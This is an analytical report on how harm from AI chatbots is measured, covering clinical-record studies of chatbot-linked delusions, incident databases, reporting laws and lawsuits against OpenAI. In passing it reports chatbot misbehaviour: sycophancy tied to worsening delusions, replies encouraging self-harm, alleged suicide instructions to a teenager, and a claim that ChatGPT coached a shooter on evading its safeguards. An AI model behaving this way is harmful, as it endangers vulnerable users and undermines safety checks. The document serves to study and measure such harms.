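The Danish share is 5.4 times Vanderbilt's, mostly because the two teams defined a case differently. The Danish researchers counted any psychiatric harm, while the Vanderbilt team counted only psychosis. Restricting the Danish cases to the 11 patients with delusions lowers the share to 0.020%, which is 1.6 times Vanderbilt's. With so few cases, the remaining difference could easily be due to chance.

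It would also be reasonable to count the 28 Vanderbilt patients with delusions about AI, since some of them had probably used a chatbot without anyone noting it. If all of them had, and if chatbot use had contributed to their delusions, Vanderbilt's share would double to 0.026% and exceed the Danish share for delusions.

Vanderbilt's later data and broader keyword search should both have raised its share. Its data end ten months after the Danish data, by which time more people used chatbots, and 24 of its 28 cases date from after May 2024. Only 15 of the 28 cases matched the keyword "ChatGPT", so a search for that word alone could have missed up to 13, although "chatbot" would have caught some of those.

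Differences between the two populations probably had the opposite effect. The Danish patients had an average of 198 notes each, while Лищук's totals work out to fewer than three encounters per Vanderbilt patient. One encounter can produce several notes, so the two numbers are not directly comparable, but Danish staff probably had many more occasions to hear about a chatbot. Vanderbilt's total may also include many people with mild problems and one or two appointments, who enlarge the denominator but seldom add a case. If 5% of Vanderbilt's patients had psychosis, a share chosen only for illustration, dividing the 28 cases by the number of those patients alone would give a rate of 0.26%, 20 times the published figure.

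The last difference is how often clinicians asked about chatbots and recorded the answers. The Danish researchers say staff did not systematically ask patients about chatbot use. The Vanderbilt team started its study because clinicians had noticed such cases, which suggests at least some were alert to the problem. But if Vanderbilt's clinicians were about a fifth as likely as the Danish ones to record such a case, the true shares would be nearly equal even without adjusting for definitions. Nobody has measured that likelihood for either group, and the Danish researchers warn against treating their count as a rate of harm.

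### Correcting for questions nobody asked

Clinical notes very likely omit most chatbot use. Only 126 of the 53,974 Danish patients, or 0.23%, had a note containing a search term. If one patient in ten used a chatbot during those years, which seems a cautious guess, the notes captured about 2% of users. Clinicians presumably record harmful use more often than harmless use, but only when they learn of it.

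Many patients don't volunteer that they use chatbots. McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, surveyed 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 in November 2025. About 19% had asked a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed. Of these, 63% had told nobody, and only 16% had told a trusted adult such as a parent, teacher or physician, so at most 16% had told a physician. Someone who is losing touch with reality might be more secretive than these young people, or might talk about the chatbot constantly.

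The simplest correction divides the number of recorded cases by r, the share of all cases among patients in which a clinician learned of the chatbot's role and wrote it down:

estimated cases = recorded cases / r

The table applies it to both studies for several assumed values of r.

| Assumed r | Danish patients | Share of all Danish patients | Vanderbilt patients | Share of all Vanderbilt patients |
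| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 38 | 0.07% | 28 | 0.013% |
| 50% | 76 | 0.14% | 56 | 0.026% |
| 20% | 190 | 0.35% | 140 | 0.065% |
| 10% | 380 | 0.70% | 280 | 0.13% |
| 5% | 760 | 1.4% | 560 | 0.26% |
| 2% | 1,900 | 3.5% | 1,400 | 0.65% |

The estimates vary by a factor of 50, far more than chance could explain. The 95% confidence interval for a count of 38 runs from about 27 to 52, a factor of two. The estimate is also most sensitive to r when r is low. Lowering r from 50% to 45% adds eight Danish patients to the estimate, while lowering it from 10% to 5% adds 380. The correction also magnifies the raters' mistakes. At an r of 5%, each patient they wrongly counted as harmed adds 20 patients to the estimate.

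It helps to split r into steps. Let a be the share of affected patients whom clinicians ask about chatbots, t the share of those who answer truthfully, v the share of the others who bring it up unprompted, and w the chance that the clinician writes it down. Then:

r = (a × t + (1 − a) × v) × w

Suppose clinicians ask 20% of affected patients, 70% of those asked answer truthfully, 10% of those not asked volunteer the information, and clinicians record 80% of what they hear. Then r is about 18%, and the 38 Danish cases would represent about 216 affected patients. These values are guesses, except for v, for which McBain and colleagues' 16% is a rough ceiling. Relatives can also tell a clinician what a patient conceals, as B's sister might, which would raise r.

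A hospital could measure r directly by giving a random sample of patients a structured interview about chatbots and then checking their usual clinicians' existing notes. If the interviews uncovered 40 cases and six of them appeared in the notes, r would be 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 30%. The Danish estimate would then be about 250 patients (range roughly 130 to 670). Even this modest precision depends on finding 40 cases, which would take more than 11,000 interviews if 0.35% of patients were affected. Interviewing only patients with new psychosis would require far fewer interviews, but the resulting r would apply only to them.

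### Awareness and rising counts

The same formula shows how the number of recorded cases can rise without any change in the harm. If clinicians in the example began to ask 50% of affected patients instead of 20%, r would rise from about 18% to 32%, and recorded cases would increase by 82%. If they asked all of them, recorded cases would more than triple.

Clinicians may be starting to ask about chatbot use more routinely. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) calls for routine assessment of chatbot use in patients with new psychosis, unstable mood or behavioural problems, and *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI* proposes a structure for these conversations. Routine questions would greatly improve the data, but recorded cases would rise sharply in the month a hospital introduced them, even if the true number of cases had not changed.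 Analysts would have to treat the counts before and after that month as separate series.

Østergaard attributes part of the Danish rise to staff awareness, but he also told Aarhus University that the study shows only "the tip of the iceberg". Both views can be true, because greater awareness leads staff to record cases that would otherwise be missing from the notes.

At Vanderbilt, four cases date from the 17 months before OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and 24 from the 23 months after, so the average monthly count rose about 4.5-fold. The researchers note that the later period coincides with GPT-4o's known sycophancy. But more people were using chatbots by then, and clinicians had heard more about AI psychosis, so the timing alone doesn't show which of these explains the rise.

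Notes about harmless chatbot use offer a partial check on whether harm is rising. Suppose mentions of harmful use rise from 10 to 30 a year while mentions of harmless use rise from 20 to 60. That would suggest that more patients were using chatbots, or that staff were recording all kinds of use more often. If mentions of harmless use stayed at 20, harm per user might have risen, but staff might also have learned to look for harm in particular, which this check can't detect.

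### What clinicians report in surveys

Surveys avoid the problem of incomplete notes by asking clinicians what they remember. *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals* describes the American Psychological Association survey in which 15% of psychologists reported patients with distorted thinking or delusions. In April 2026 the association invited a random sample of more than 22,000 licensed psychologists, and 1,242 responded, which it reports as a 6.3% completion rate. If the 15% refers to all respondents, it represents about 186 people, who would be only about 0.9% of everyone invited if none of the nonrespondents had such a patient. The association's wording is unclear, however, and the 15% may cover only respondents whose patients had ongoing conversations with chatbots, in which case the share of all respondents could be lower.

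Taken at face value, the survey suggests much more harm than the Vanderbilt records do. If each psychologist had treated 100 patients since chatbots became common, about 0.16% of patients would have to be affected for 15% of psychologists to have at least one affected patient. That is 12 times Vanderbilt's share. This could mean that Vanderbilt's notes contain only about 8% of cases, but "distorted thinking" is a looser criterion than psychosis, and psychologists who had seen such a patient had more reason to answer the survey.

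A smaller survey produced an ambiguous result that could be mistaken for a measurement of harm. JMIR Publications' *The Society of Digital Psychiatry AI Psychosis Survey Results* reports 97 submissions from January and February 2026. Of the 93 respondents who answered whether they had treated anyone whose "beliefs or symptoms were influenced" by AI, 31 said yes. But the summary describes this third as professionals who have encountered people using AI for mental health purposes, either directly or through a close colleague. The influence could have been good or bad, and members of a digital psychiatry society are more likely than most clinicians to ask about chatbots.

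Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* reports that The New York Times heard from more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists about their experiences. A forensic psychiatrist in California said that chatbots had intensified the delusions of two of the roughly 30 people she had evaluated for violent felony charges that year. That is about 7%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 22%, and it applies only to people facing such charges who were referred to a psychiatrist.

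A psychologist at Vanderbilt described seven patients in one year whose delusions had escalated after long conversations with AI. If all seven are in the Vanderbilt study, one clinician treated a quarter of its cases. She may specialise in psychosis, or she may ask questions that her colleagues don't.

By contrast, John Torous, a psychiatrist in Boston, expected a wave of patients after reading about AI psychosis, but it never came, according to Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026). This fits well with Vanderbilt's figure of one case per 7,700 patients. At that rate, a clinic that saw 1,000 people over the same period would have about a one in eight chance of recording any cases. His experience would also fit a higher rate if patients in Boston didn't mention their chatbot use.

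### Why patients can mislead about everyone else

Even perfect notes would describe only people in care, and this can distort the apparent relationship between chatbot use and illness. The problem is called Berkson's bias, after Joseph Berkson, who described it in 1946. It arises when both the exposure (here, chatbot use) and the illness affect a person's chance of becoming a patient.

In an invented population of 100,000 people, 10% use chatbots heavily and 1% have psychosis. The two are unrelated, so 1% of heavy users and 1% of everyone else have psychosis. The rates in a hospital's records depend on who goes to that hospital.

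In the first scenario, 60% of people with psychosis are in psychiatric care, whether or not they use chatbots. Among people without psychosis, 10% of heavy users are in care, compared with 2% of the rest, because lonely or anxious people tend to use chatbots more. In the second scenario, only 2% of people without psychosis are in care, regardless of chatbot use. Among people with psychosis, 60% of heavy users are in care, compared with 30% of the rest, because families are alarmed when a psychotic relative talks to a chatbot all night.

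| | Heavy users: with psychosis / all | Others: with psychosis / all |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole population | 100 / 10,000 (1%) | 900 / 90,000 (1%) |
| Patients, first scenario | 60 / 1,050 (6%) | 540 / 2,322 (23%) |
| Patients, second scenario | 60 / 258 (23%) | 270 / 2,052 (13%) |

A researcher in the first hospital would wrongly conclude that heavy chatbot use protects against psychosis, and one in the second would wrongly conclude that it nearly doubles the risk.

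Chatbot use seems to be more common among people in care. McBain and colleagues found that 28% of young people who had recently discussed their mental health with a physician had asked a chatbot for advice, which implies about 17% among the rest. The difference persisted after adjustment for age, sex and other characteristics. This difference doesn't show which of the two scenarios is more realistic, because the survey did not include questions about diagnoses.

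The Vanderbilt comparison involves even more selection. All 73 patients were in care, had a diagnosis of psychosis and had a note that mentioned AI. The 17 neutral users therefore poorly represent people with psychosis who use chatbots without trouble, most of whom probably have no such note. Researchers would need to ask every patient with psychosis about chatbot use, including those whose notes never mention it, to find out whether first-episode patients are at higher risk. They would also need to include people who never became patients to find out whether chatbots make healthy people ill.

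## Incident databases and reporting schemes

Unlike clinical studies, which cover the patients of one hospital or region, incident databases record events from anywhere, including harms to people who never see a doctor. However, nearly all of their entries begin with a news story. Three are widely used: the AI Incident Database (AIID), the OECD's monitor, and the AI Incident Tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

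### How an event becomes an entry

Anyone can submit a source, usually a news article, to the AIID, and an editor decides what to do with it. But 123 named contributors made 84% of the 5,866 submissions that Mengesha and colleagues counted. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) found in *From Incidents to Insights* that the most frequent submitters are current or former AIID editors.

The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) requires each entry to have a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, harm or near harm, and at least one adequate source. Editors judge the causal role by asking whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. They apply this test to what the source alleges and do not investigate the event, so an entry is not a finding that AI caused the harm. A disturbing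 chatbot reply doesn't qualify on its own; editors look for a consequence, such as psychological injury or someone acting on the reply.

The AI Incident Database (AIID) adds later articles about an event to the existing entry, along with any related lawsuit or regulator's inquiry. In March 2025 it held 962 incidents supported by 4,743 reports, with 1 to 58 reports per incident.

The OECD's monitor is automated. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day, groups those about the same event, and passes on the groups that concern AI. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a small language model discards groups that seem irrelevant. A larger one sorts the rest into incidents (harm occurred), hazards (harm could plausibly follow) and unrelated events. Another model uses three of the articles to summarize the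 event and rate its severity. It also compares the new event with the ten most similar existing entries to decide whether to merge them.

The OECD's monitor collects articles about an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to appear as a separate event. If a newspaper reports a suicide in May, the family sues in August and the company settles the following year, the monitor could have three entries where the AIID would have one.

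The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* also includes events that AIID editors would normally reject. The AIID's guide excludes general warnings, as well as outages with no documented serious consequence. In November 2026, the monitor listed a Federal Reserve survey about financial risk as a hazard and a Microsoft outage as an incident, although Microsoft denied that AI had caused the outage.

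MIT's tracker takes its incidents from the AIID. A language model reads the AIID's reports and classifies each incident by cause, type of risk, and severity in ten categories of harm. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* gives the number of classified incidents as 1,600. Because the tracker and the AIID use the same reports, a trend that appears in both is only one piece of evidence.

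| | AIID | OECD monitor | MIT tracker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source | Submitted articles and documents | Groups of news articles | The AIID's reports |
| Who applies the inclusion rule | Editors | Language models | AIID editors |
| Later reports of the same event | Join the existing entry | Often create a new entry after four days | As in the AIID |
| Who rates severity | No one, as a standard part of an entry | Language model | Language model |

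By 2024, people had classified 214 of more than 750 AIID incidents by hand under a scheme that distinguishes types of harm (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, 2024). But human ratings of severity are not very consistent. Two experts independently rated ten incidents for the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), and their agreement on severity was only 0.31 on weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses.

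Several language models agreed with the experts' final consensus at least as well as the experts had agreed with each other, but that is a low standard, and the test covered only ten incidents. The models did much worse at assigning risk levels under the EU's AI Act, where four of the eight agreed with the experts less often than expected by chance. The researchers improved the instructions until the best model reached the human baseline, but they tested them on the same ten incidents, so the improvement may not carry over to others. The MIT AI Risk Initiative advises users to treat the tracker's trends as indicative only.

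### Why the counts are not rates

By early December 2026, the OECD listed about 19,700 incidents and hazards. The numbering in the much smaller AI Incident Database (AIID) has passed 1,780, judging by an entry in its *Chatbot developers* about a 15-year-old's suicide in Lebanon. The OECD's list is about eleven times as long, but not every entry is a separate harm. When Mengesha and colleagues examined the OECD's monitor earlier in the year, 37% of the entries were hazards, and many of the others were duplicates or general stories about a trend.

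The AIID's growth depends partly on what its editors choose to research. They added 148 entries between May and July 2026 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*), compared with 101, 108 and 109 in the three previous quarters (roundups of November 2025, February 2026 and May 2026). At least 15 of the 148 concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people, because Atherton had searched its local media and worked backwards through older stories. An equally thorough search elsewhere might have produced a similar cluster.

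Entries can also be added long after the event. Of the 148, Atherton groups 11 under chatbots and risks such as self-harm and violence. At least eight of those 11 describe events from 2024 or 2025, and one concerns an AI-generated video, not a chatbot. Sorting entries by event date avoids mistaking old cases for new ones, but it makes recent months look safer than they were because many of their cases have not been added yet.

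The lack of a denominator makes comparisons between products just as unreliable. At least eight of the 11 entries involve ChatGPT, but Mengesha and colleagues put its share of web traffic to the main AI platforms at roughly 60% to 75%. If every chatbot were equally harmful per visit, ChatGPT would account for about seven or eight of the 11. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to present incident counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible measure of exposure.

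The unit of analysis also varies between entries. One new entry concerns scammers who used a fake image of a missing puppy to seek money from a couple in Florida. Another concerns the messaging platform Discord, whose automated moderation reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake. Each counts as one incident. Paeth and colleagues describe the same problem with the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm helped the authorities wrongly accuse families of fraud. Editors could create one entry for the whole scandal or one for every family.

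Counting victims instead of entries can make the measurement worse. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to find AIID entries from 2025 in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The model found 12 entries and estimated that they contained between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm. Nearly all of these came from two entries. One was about OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal thinking, which measures distress rather than bad replies or deaths.

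Private harms rarely reach an incident database. Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages that an event must pass to appear in one. Someone has to notice the harm, connect it to AI, record it and report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit its definition. Differences in the chance of passing each stage multiply. If a public, dramatic death had a 90% chance at each stage, 53% of such deaths would become entries. If a slow, private decline had a 50% chance at each stage, only 1.6% of such cases would. The database would then overrepresent the deaths relative to the declines by a factor of 34.

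### More harm or more coverage

According to *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026), reported incidents grew by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and the 2025 total had passed the 2024 total by October. Reports of malicious use, such as scams and disinformation, grew eightfold from 2022. Since 2023, incidents linked to deepfake video have outnumbered those linked to self-driving vehicles, facial recognition and content moderation combined. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for about half of all reported incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*.

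Incident counts rise with use and with reporting, and Atherton told Booth that part of the surge in incidents reflects greater media scrutiny. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, infers from the surge that current efforts to prevent harm may be falling short, but the counts alone cannot support that conclusion.

The OECD reports that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, even as they seem to receive more attention. This is consistent with journalists simply writing more about AI, but the share could also fall while harm grew if stories about investment and new products increased faster. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts incidents into 14 themes and classifies each by whether its share of coverage is rising, falling or intermittent. These shares are hard to interpret for the same reason, since a theme can lose share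 because another has become more newsworthy.

There is good reason to believe that harm from deepfakes has grown. The tools have become far better and easier to obtain, and a fake video that circulates publicly leaves evidence that a journalist can examine. Some figures also do not depend on the number of news stories. Booth cites an estimate that Grok, xAI's chatbot, was producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour around the start of 2026, or about 160,000 a day. By comparison, the AIID added 12 entries on synthetic sexual imagery between May and July. Counts this small are almost no help in estimating how fast the harm has grown.

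The evidence on chatbots is weaker. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD's monitor for US incidents in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general stories, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. Most of the increase in entries came from repeated coverage, including stories about lawsuits. They also estimated that conversations in which US users sought support about suicide or self-harm had tripled. Growing use alone could therefore explain the rise from one case to three, but with such small numbers, so could chance.

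### A framework for separating the two

Mengesha and colleagues' framework estimates exposure and harm separately for two periods, then compares the growth in exposure with the growth in harm. Exposure means the opportunity for harm, such as the number of relevant conversations. Each estimate belongs to one of four tiers of evidence.

| Tier | How the analyst obtains the estimate |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Reads it directly from an authoritative source, such as official crash reports |
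| 2 | Combines several partial sources |
| 3 | Asks experts for a plausible range |
| 4 | Gives no estimate, because the range spans a factor of more than 100 or the experts cannot agree |

The framework then assigns the harm to a category. If exposure is growing, the harm is "escalating" when harm per exposure is rising and "mitigating" when it is falling. If exposure is shrinking, the same two trends are called "concentrating" and "receding". When the evidence can't establish a trend, the harm is "unclassifiable".

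The main case study estimates the number of conversations in which a chatbot gave a bad reply to a US user seeking support about suicide or self-harm. No public source gave complete data on such conversations, so the researchers used tier 2. They started with the number of weekly ChatGPT users, scaled it up to include other chatbots, and took the US share. They then applied OpenAI's figures for the share of weekly users with signs of suicidal planning or intent (0.15%) and the share of bad replies in its tests.

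| | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Conversations with a bad reply (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Harm per exposure | 60% | 33% | 0.55 times |

The framework classifies the trend as mitigating, even though harm grew by two thirds, because exposure tripled. The researchers have medium confidence in this classification, giving it a probability of 59%, compared with 32% for unclassifiable and 10% for escalating. These probabilities depend on their assumption that the harm estimates could be off by a factor of two in either direction and the exposure estimates by a factor of 1.5.

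The finding that chatbots became safer per conversation comes almost entirely from the assumed share of bad replies. The researchers calculated harm by multiplying each month's conversations by this share, so dividing harm by exposure gives the same share back, averaged over the year. The fall from 60% to 33% is therefore OpenAI's progress on deliberately difficult test conversations. It would be the same even if the number of users were ten times too high in both years. If ordinary conversations improved less than the test ones, or if other companies' chatbots did not improve at all, the true fall would be smaller.

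The databases contributed very little to this result because the framework uses their counts as a minimum for the true harm, and a minimum of a few cases barely affects an estimate in the millions. A database would matter much more for a harm that is hard to hide, such as a fatal crash.

### How drug safety uses similar reports

Drug regulators have faced the same problem for decades. Doctors, patients and manufacturers send them reports of suspected side effects, but nobody knows how many cases go unreported, and the reports don't include the number of people who took the drug without trouble. Analysts can still compare the mix of reports about one drug with the mix for others. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) does this with a two-by-two table:

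PRR = (a / (a + b)) / (c / (c + d))

Here a is the number of reports that link the product of interest to the event of interest, and b is the number that link it to any other event. The letters c and d are the corresponding numbers for all other products. If the event makes up the same share of reports for every product, the PRR is 1. Under a common rule of thumb, a PRR of at least 2 is a possible signal if there are at least three cases and the difference passes a basic statistical test.

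The following invented table applies the formula to chatbots.

| | Delusions | Other problems | All reports | Share with delusions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot A | 10 | 190 | 200 | 5% |
| Other chatbots | 40 | 760 | 800 | 5% |

The PRR for chatbot A is 5% divided by 5%, or 1. The analyst can calculate it without knowing how many people use the chatbot. If users of chatbot A were half as likely to report problems of every kind, its row would become 5 and 95, and the PRR would still be 1.

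Publicity about one kind of harm removes this protection. Suppose a newspaper publishes an article about a man who became delusional while using chatbot A. Thirty more users or relatives recognise their own experience and report it. Chatbot A now has 40 reports of delusions out of 230, or 17.4%, and its PRR rises to 3.5. This easily meets the rule of thumb for a signal, although the chatbot has not become more dangerous.

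The same article can hide a real problem elsewhere. Suppose that 200 of the 800 reports about other chatbots concern chatbot B, and that 20 of those mention delusions. Before the article, B's share is 10%, compared with 3.75% for all the other chatbots including A, so its PRR is 2.7. After the article, the comparison share rises to 7.2% because of the extra reports about A. B's PRR drops to 1.4 and the signal disappears. An analyst who knows when the article appeared can repeat the calculation using only earlier reports, but this may leave too few cases.

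The PRR compares shares of reports, so even an undistorted PRR of 3.5 would not mean that users of A were 3.5 times as likely to become delusional. A product can have a high share of delusion reports because it causes few other problems. Regulators use the ratio to choose which cases to investigate, not to estimate risk.

### What AI databases would need to record

A meaningful PRR for AI products would require one record per affected person, with duplicates linked, and each record would need to identify the product and model version. More than a third of incidents since 2023 involve an unknown developer, according to Booth. Even a known product name may not be enough, because a chatbot can change substantially while keeping the same name.

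The database would also need reports of ordinary problems. In drug safety, much of the comparison data consists of complaints such as nausea and rashes. The AIID deliberately leaves out routine errors and inconvenience, so its "other problems" column would contain mostly newsworthy harms. A chatbot with thousands of trivial complaints and a few cases of delusions could look the same in the database as one with only the delusions.

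Finally, each record would need a standard code for the event, the date of the report, and a note of who reported it and why. Without these details, an analyst could not identify a wave of reports that followed a news story. The OECD has laid some of the groundwork by publishing a common reporting framework with 29 criteria for describing incidents. It has also been developing a way for people to submit incidents directly. This would add cases that never reached the news, but the people submitting them would still be self-selected.

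### Voluntary and mandatory reporting

Voluntary schemes can pick up harms that nobody defined in advance, but they depend on who is willing to report, and companies seldom are. Since 2023, the AIID has recorded official responses from the developers or operators of the AI systems involved, but Richards and colleagues found such responses for only 5.8% of new incidents. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* noted in 2024 that the databases relied on citizen reports, volunteer work and inconsistent donations, and called for a comprehensive reporting policy.

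In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026), who founded the AIID, attributes companies' silence largely to the law, because a written record of harm may become evidence against them in court. Many companies instead keep user complaints and bug reports, which contain some of the same information without describing anything as harm.

A legal duty to report can overcome some of this reluctance. It specifies who must report, what they must report and by when, so failing to report becomes a violation. A regulator can also require companies to report usage, which would supply the denominator for calculating rates of harm. But a company can report only the harms it knows about, and a chatbot provider seldom learns that a user was later hospitalized.

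The EU's AI Act contains two incident-reporting duties. Article 73 covers "serious incidents" involving high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring or medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the obligations for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported that month. Article 55 applies to providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, so it is more relevant to chatbots such as ChatGPT.

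The Act's definition of a serious incident includes a death or serious harm to a person's health that an AI system directly or indirectly led to, so one suicide could qualify. A lost job, a broken marriage or a year of growing isolation would not normally count as serious harm to health. Before reporting even a death, the provider would have to learn of it and recognise a probable link to its model. Mengesha and colleagues note that the Act does not require the authorities to combine or publish the reports, so it may produce no figures that outside researchers can use.

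California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, excludes individual psychiatric harm much more clearly. It applies only to developers of the most advanced models and covers catastrophic harm, certain security breaches and loss of control over a model. Harm is catastrophic if a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. A hundred unconnected suicides after conversations with the same chatbot would not qualify, because each would be a separate incident. Developers report to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which does not have to produce its first anonymised summary until 2027.

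New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similarly narrow. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, would define a much wider range of incidents and start with voluntary reporting. McGregor recommends that governments begin with security incidents, because they already have systems for collecting software vulnerability reports and companies object less to sharing them. That approach may be politically realistic, but it would leave psychiatric harm until later.

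## Evidence from lawsuits and court-ordered disclosure

A lawsuit can force a company to hand over records that no reporting law covers, including internal studies and the conversations of users who were not harmed. But lawyers choose which cases to bring, and judges decide how much of the resulting evidence the public can see.

### From complaint to public record

A US lawsuit begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiff alleges what happened and why the defendant is responsible. Nobody has tested these allegations yet. In the next stage, called discovery, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question its witnesses under oath. Courts usually issue a protective order, which limits who may see this material and allows them to use it only for the lawsuit. A party that files some of the material with the court can ask the judge to seal it, which keeps it out of the public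 record.

Federal judges are supposed to seal court records sparingly. *Order on Sealing Motions in Bartz et al v. Anthropic PBC* (2026), from a copyright case, explains that a party must overcome a "strong presumption" of public access and that citing a protective order is not enough. Both sides had asked to seal so much that the judge at first denied every pending request. However, most documents exchanged in discovery are never filed with the court, and those that are filed are there because a lawyer expected them to help one side.

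Lawsuits therefore yield three kinds of evidence, which differ greatly in what they can establish.

| Evidence | Who selects it | What it can establish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Allegations in a complaint | The plaintiff's lawyers | What the plaintiff hopes to prove |
| A plaintiff's full chat history | Nobody, if it is complete | What the user and the chatbot wrote, and in what order |
| Company-wide data and internal studies | The company, then the lawyers who file them | How common something is among users, if the study was well designed |

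Edelson PC (2026) is a law firm that filed seven of the lawsuits over the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. According to the firm, in June 2025 OpenAI's monitoring system flagged the shooter's account for planning gun violence, a safety team recommended telling the police, and the company's leaders overruled the team. OpenAI has acknowledged that it did not alert the police, but the claim that its leaders overruled the safety team is still an allegation.

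In September, Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had advised the Tumbler Ridge shooter on getting around its safeguards, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret*. A judge has since ordered the release of the conversations, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), so outsiders should be able to compare that claim with the full conversations.

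The complaints and the conversations do not show how many other accounts OpenAI flagged for the same reason, which only company-wide data could establish. If there were 10,000 such accounts and one user went on to kill people, a flag would indicate a risk of one in 10,000, compared with one in 20 if there were only 20 accounts.

### Selective counts in the Raine case

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August, in the first wrongful death suit against the company.

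According to their complaint, Adam mentioned suicide 213 times, ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, and OpenAI's own system flagged 377 messages for self-harm content. These counts are compatible with OpenAI's response that the full history shows ChatGPT directing him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had serious risk factors before he began using it.

The 213 mentions show that the subject came up repeatedly, so a system that tracked it could have detected the repetition. They don't show the number of separate occasions, because a single night's conversation can contain dozens of mentions. A word count also gives a statement of intent the same weight as a question about a news story.

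ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as the user did. This may be because it kept steering the conversation towards suicide, but chatbots also usually write much longer messages than their users, so they use most words more often. Safety messages raise the count too, because the main US crisis line is called the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline and ChatGPT mentions suicide every time it gives the full name. The family's count may therefore include some of the 100 or more directions to seek help that OpenAI cites in its defence.

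A classifier produced the 377 flags, and their number depends on the confidence cut-off. According to the complaint, 181 of the messages had a confidence score above 50% and only 23 had one above 90%. The flags are good evidence that OpenAI's software detected a problem, but they do not show that any employee saw it.

OpenAI's own count is just as selective. It includes the number of times ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help, but not the share of his suicidal messages that received such a reply. Dividing 100 by 213 would not give that share, because 100 is the number of directions to seek help and 213 is the number of mentions of suicide. The count also leaves out what else ChatGPT wrote. The family alleges that it gave Adam specific instructions, which would be unsafe however often it also directed him to seek help.

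A better analysis would classify and date the reply to every message in which Adam expressed suicidal thoughts. It could show what share of the replies were harmful and whether they got worse over time. That requires the complete history, which OpenAI filed under seal. Sealing protects the family's privacy but prevents outsiders from checking either side's selection of messages. Even the complete history could not show whether Adam, who had earlier risk factors, would have died without ChatGPT.

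KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026) reports a similar count from a newer case. Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died by suicide in Lebanon, told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" appeared 32 times in three of Mathias's ChatGPT sessions. The family believes ChatGPT used these ideas to convince Mathias that he was bound to suffer. The count shows that the theme was prominent in those three sessions, but judging how prominent it was overall would require knowing how long the sessions were, whether Mathias or ChatGPT used the words first, and what his other sessions contained.

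### The coordinated California cases

The Raine and Habib suits are part of, or are expected to join, the largest group of chatbot injury cases, Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431, the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. California uses such proceedings to bring similar lawsuits from different counties before one judge. Each plaintiff keeps a separate case, but the plaintiffs share much of the pretrial work, including discovery.

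The proceeding began in November 2025 with a petition to coordinate eight cases. The Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project represented the plaintiffs in seven of them, and the eighth was Raine. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) granted the petition on 3 February and listed twelve cases. OpenAI supported coordination. Adam Raine's father opposed it, as did the bank representing the estate of Suzanne Adams, a woman killed by her delusional son. The order paused all twelve cases until a permanent judge took over. It also barred the parties from filing motions about discovery, although those already exchanging documents had to keep negotiating over them.

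Six months later, the court was still organising the lawyers in the proceeding. Judge Ethan Schulman approved four lead counsel and a six-member steering committee in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The Lanier Law Firm's *Rachel Lanier Appointed Co-Lead Counsel in California ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation* reports 19 coordinated suits. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports four more in October that are expected to join, which would bring the total to 23 if no other case has joined or left.

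According to the petition, discovery would involve "terabytes of electronically stored data", but none of OpenAI's internal studies seems to have become public through the proceeding so far. It has mostly supplied allegations, which are detailed and often include quotes from chat logs but cannot show how common such cases are.

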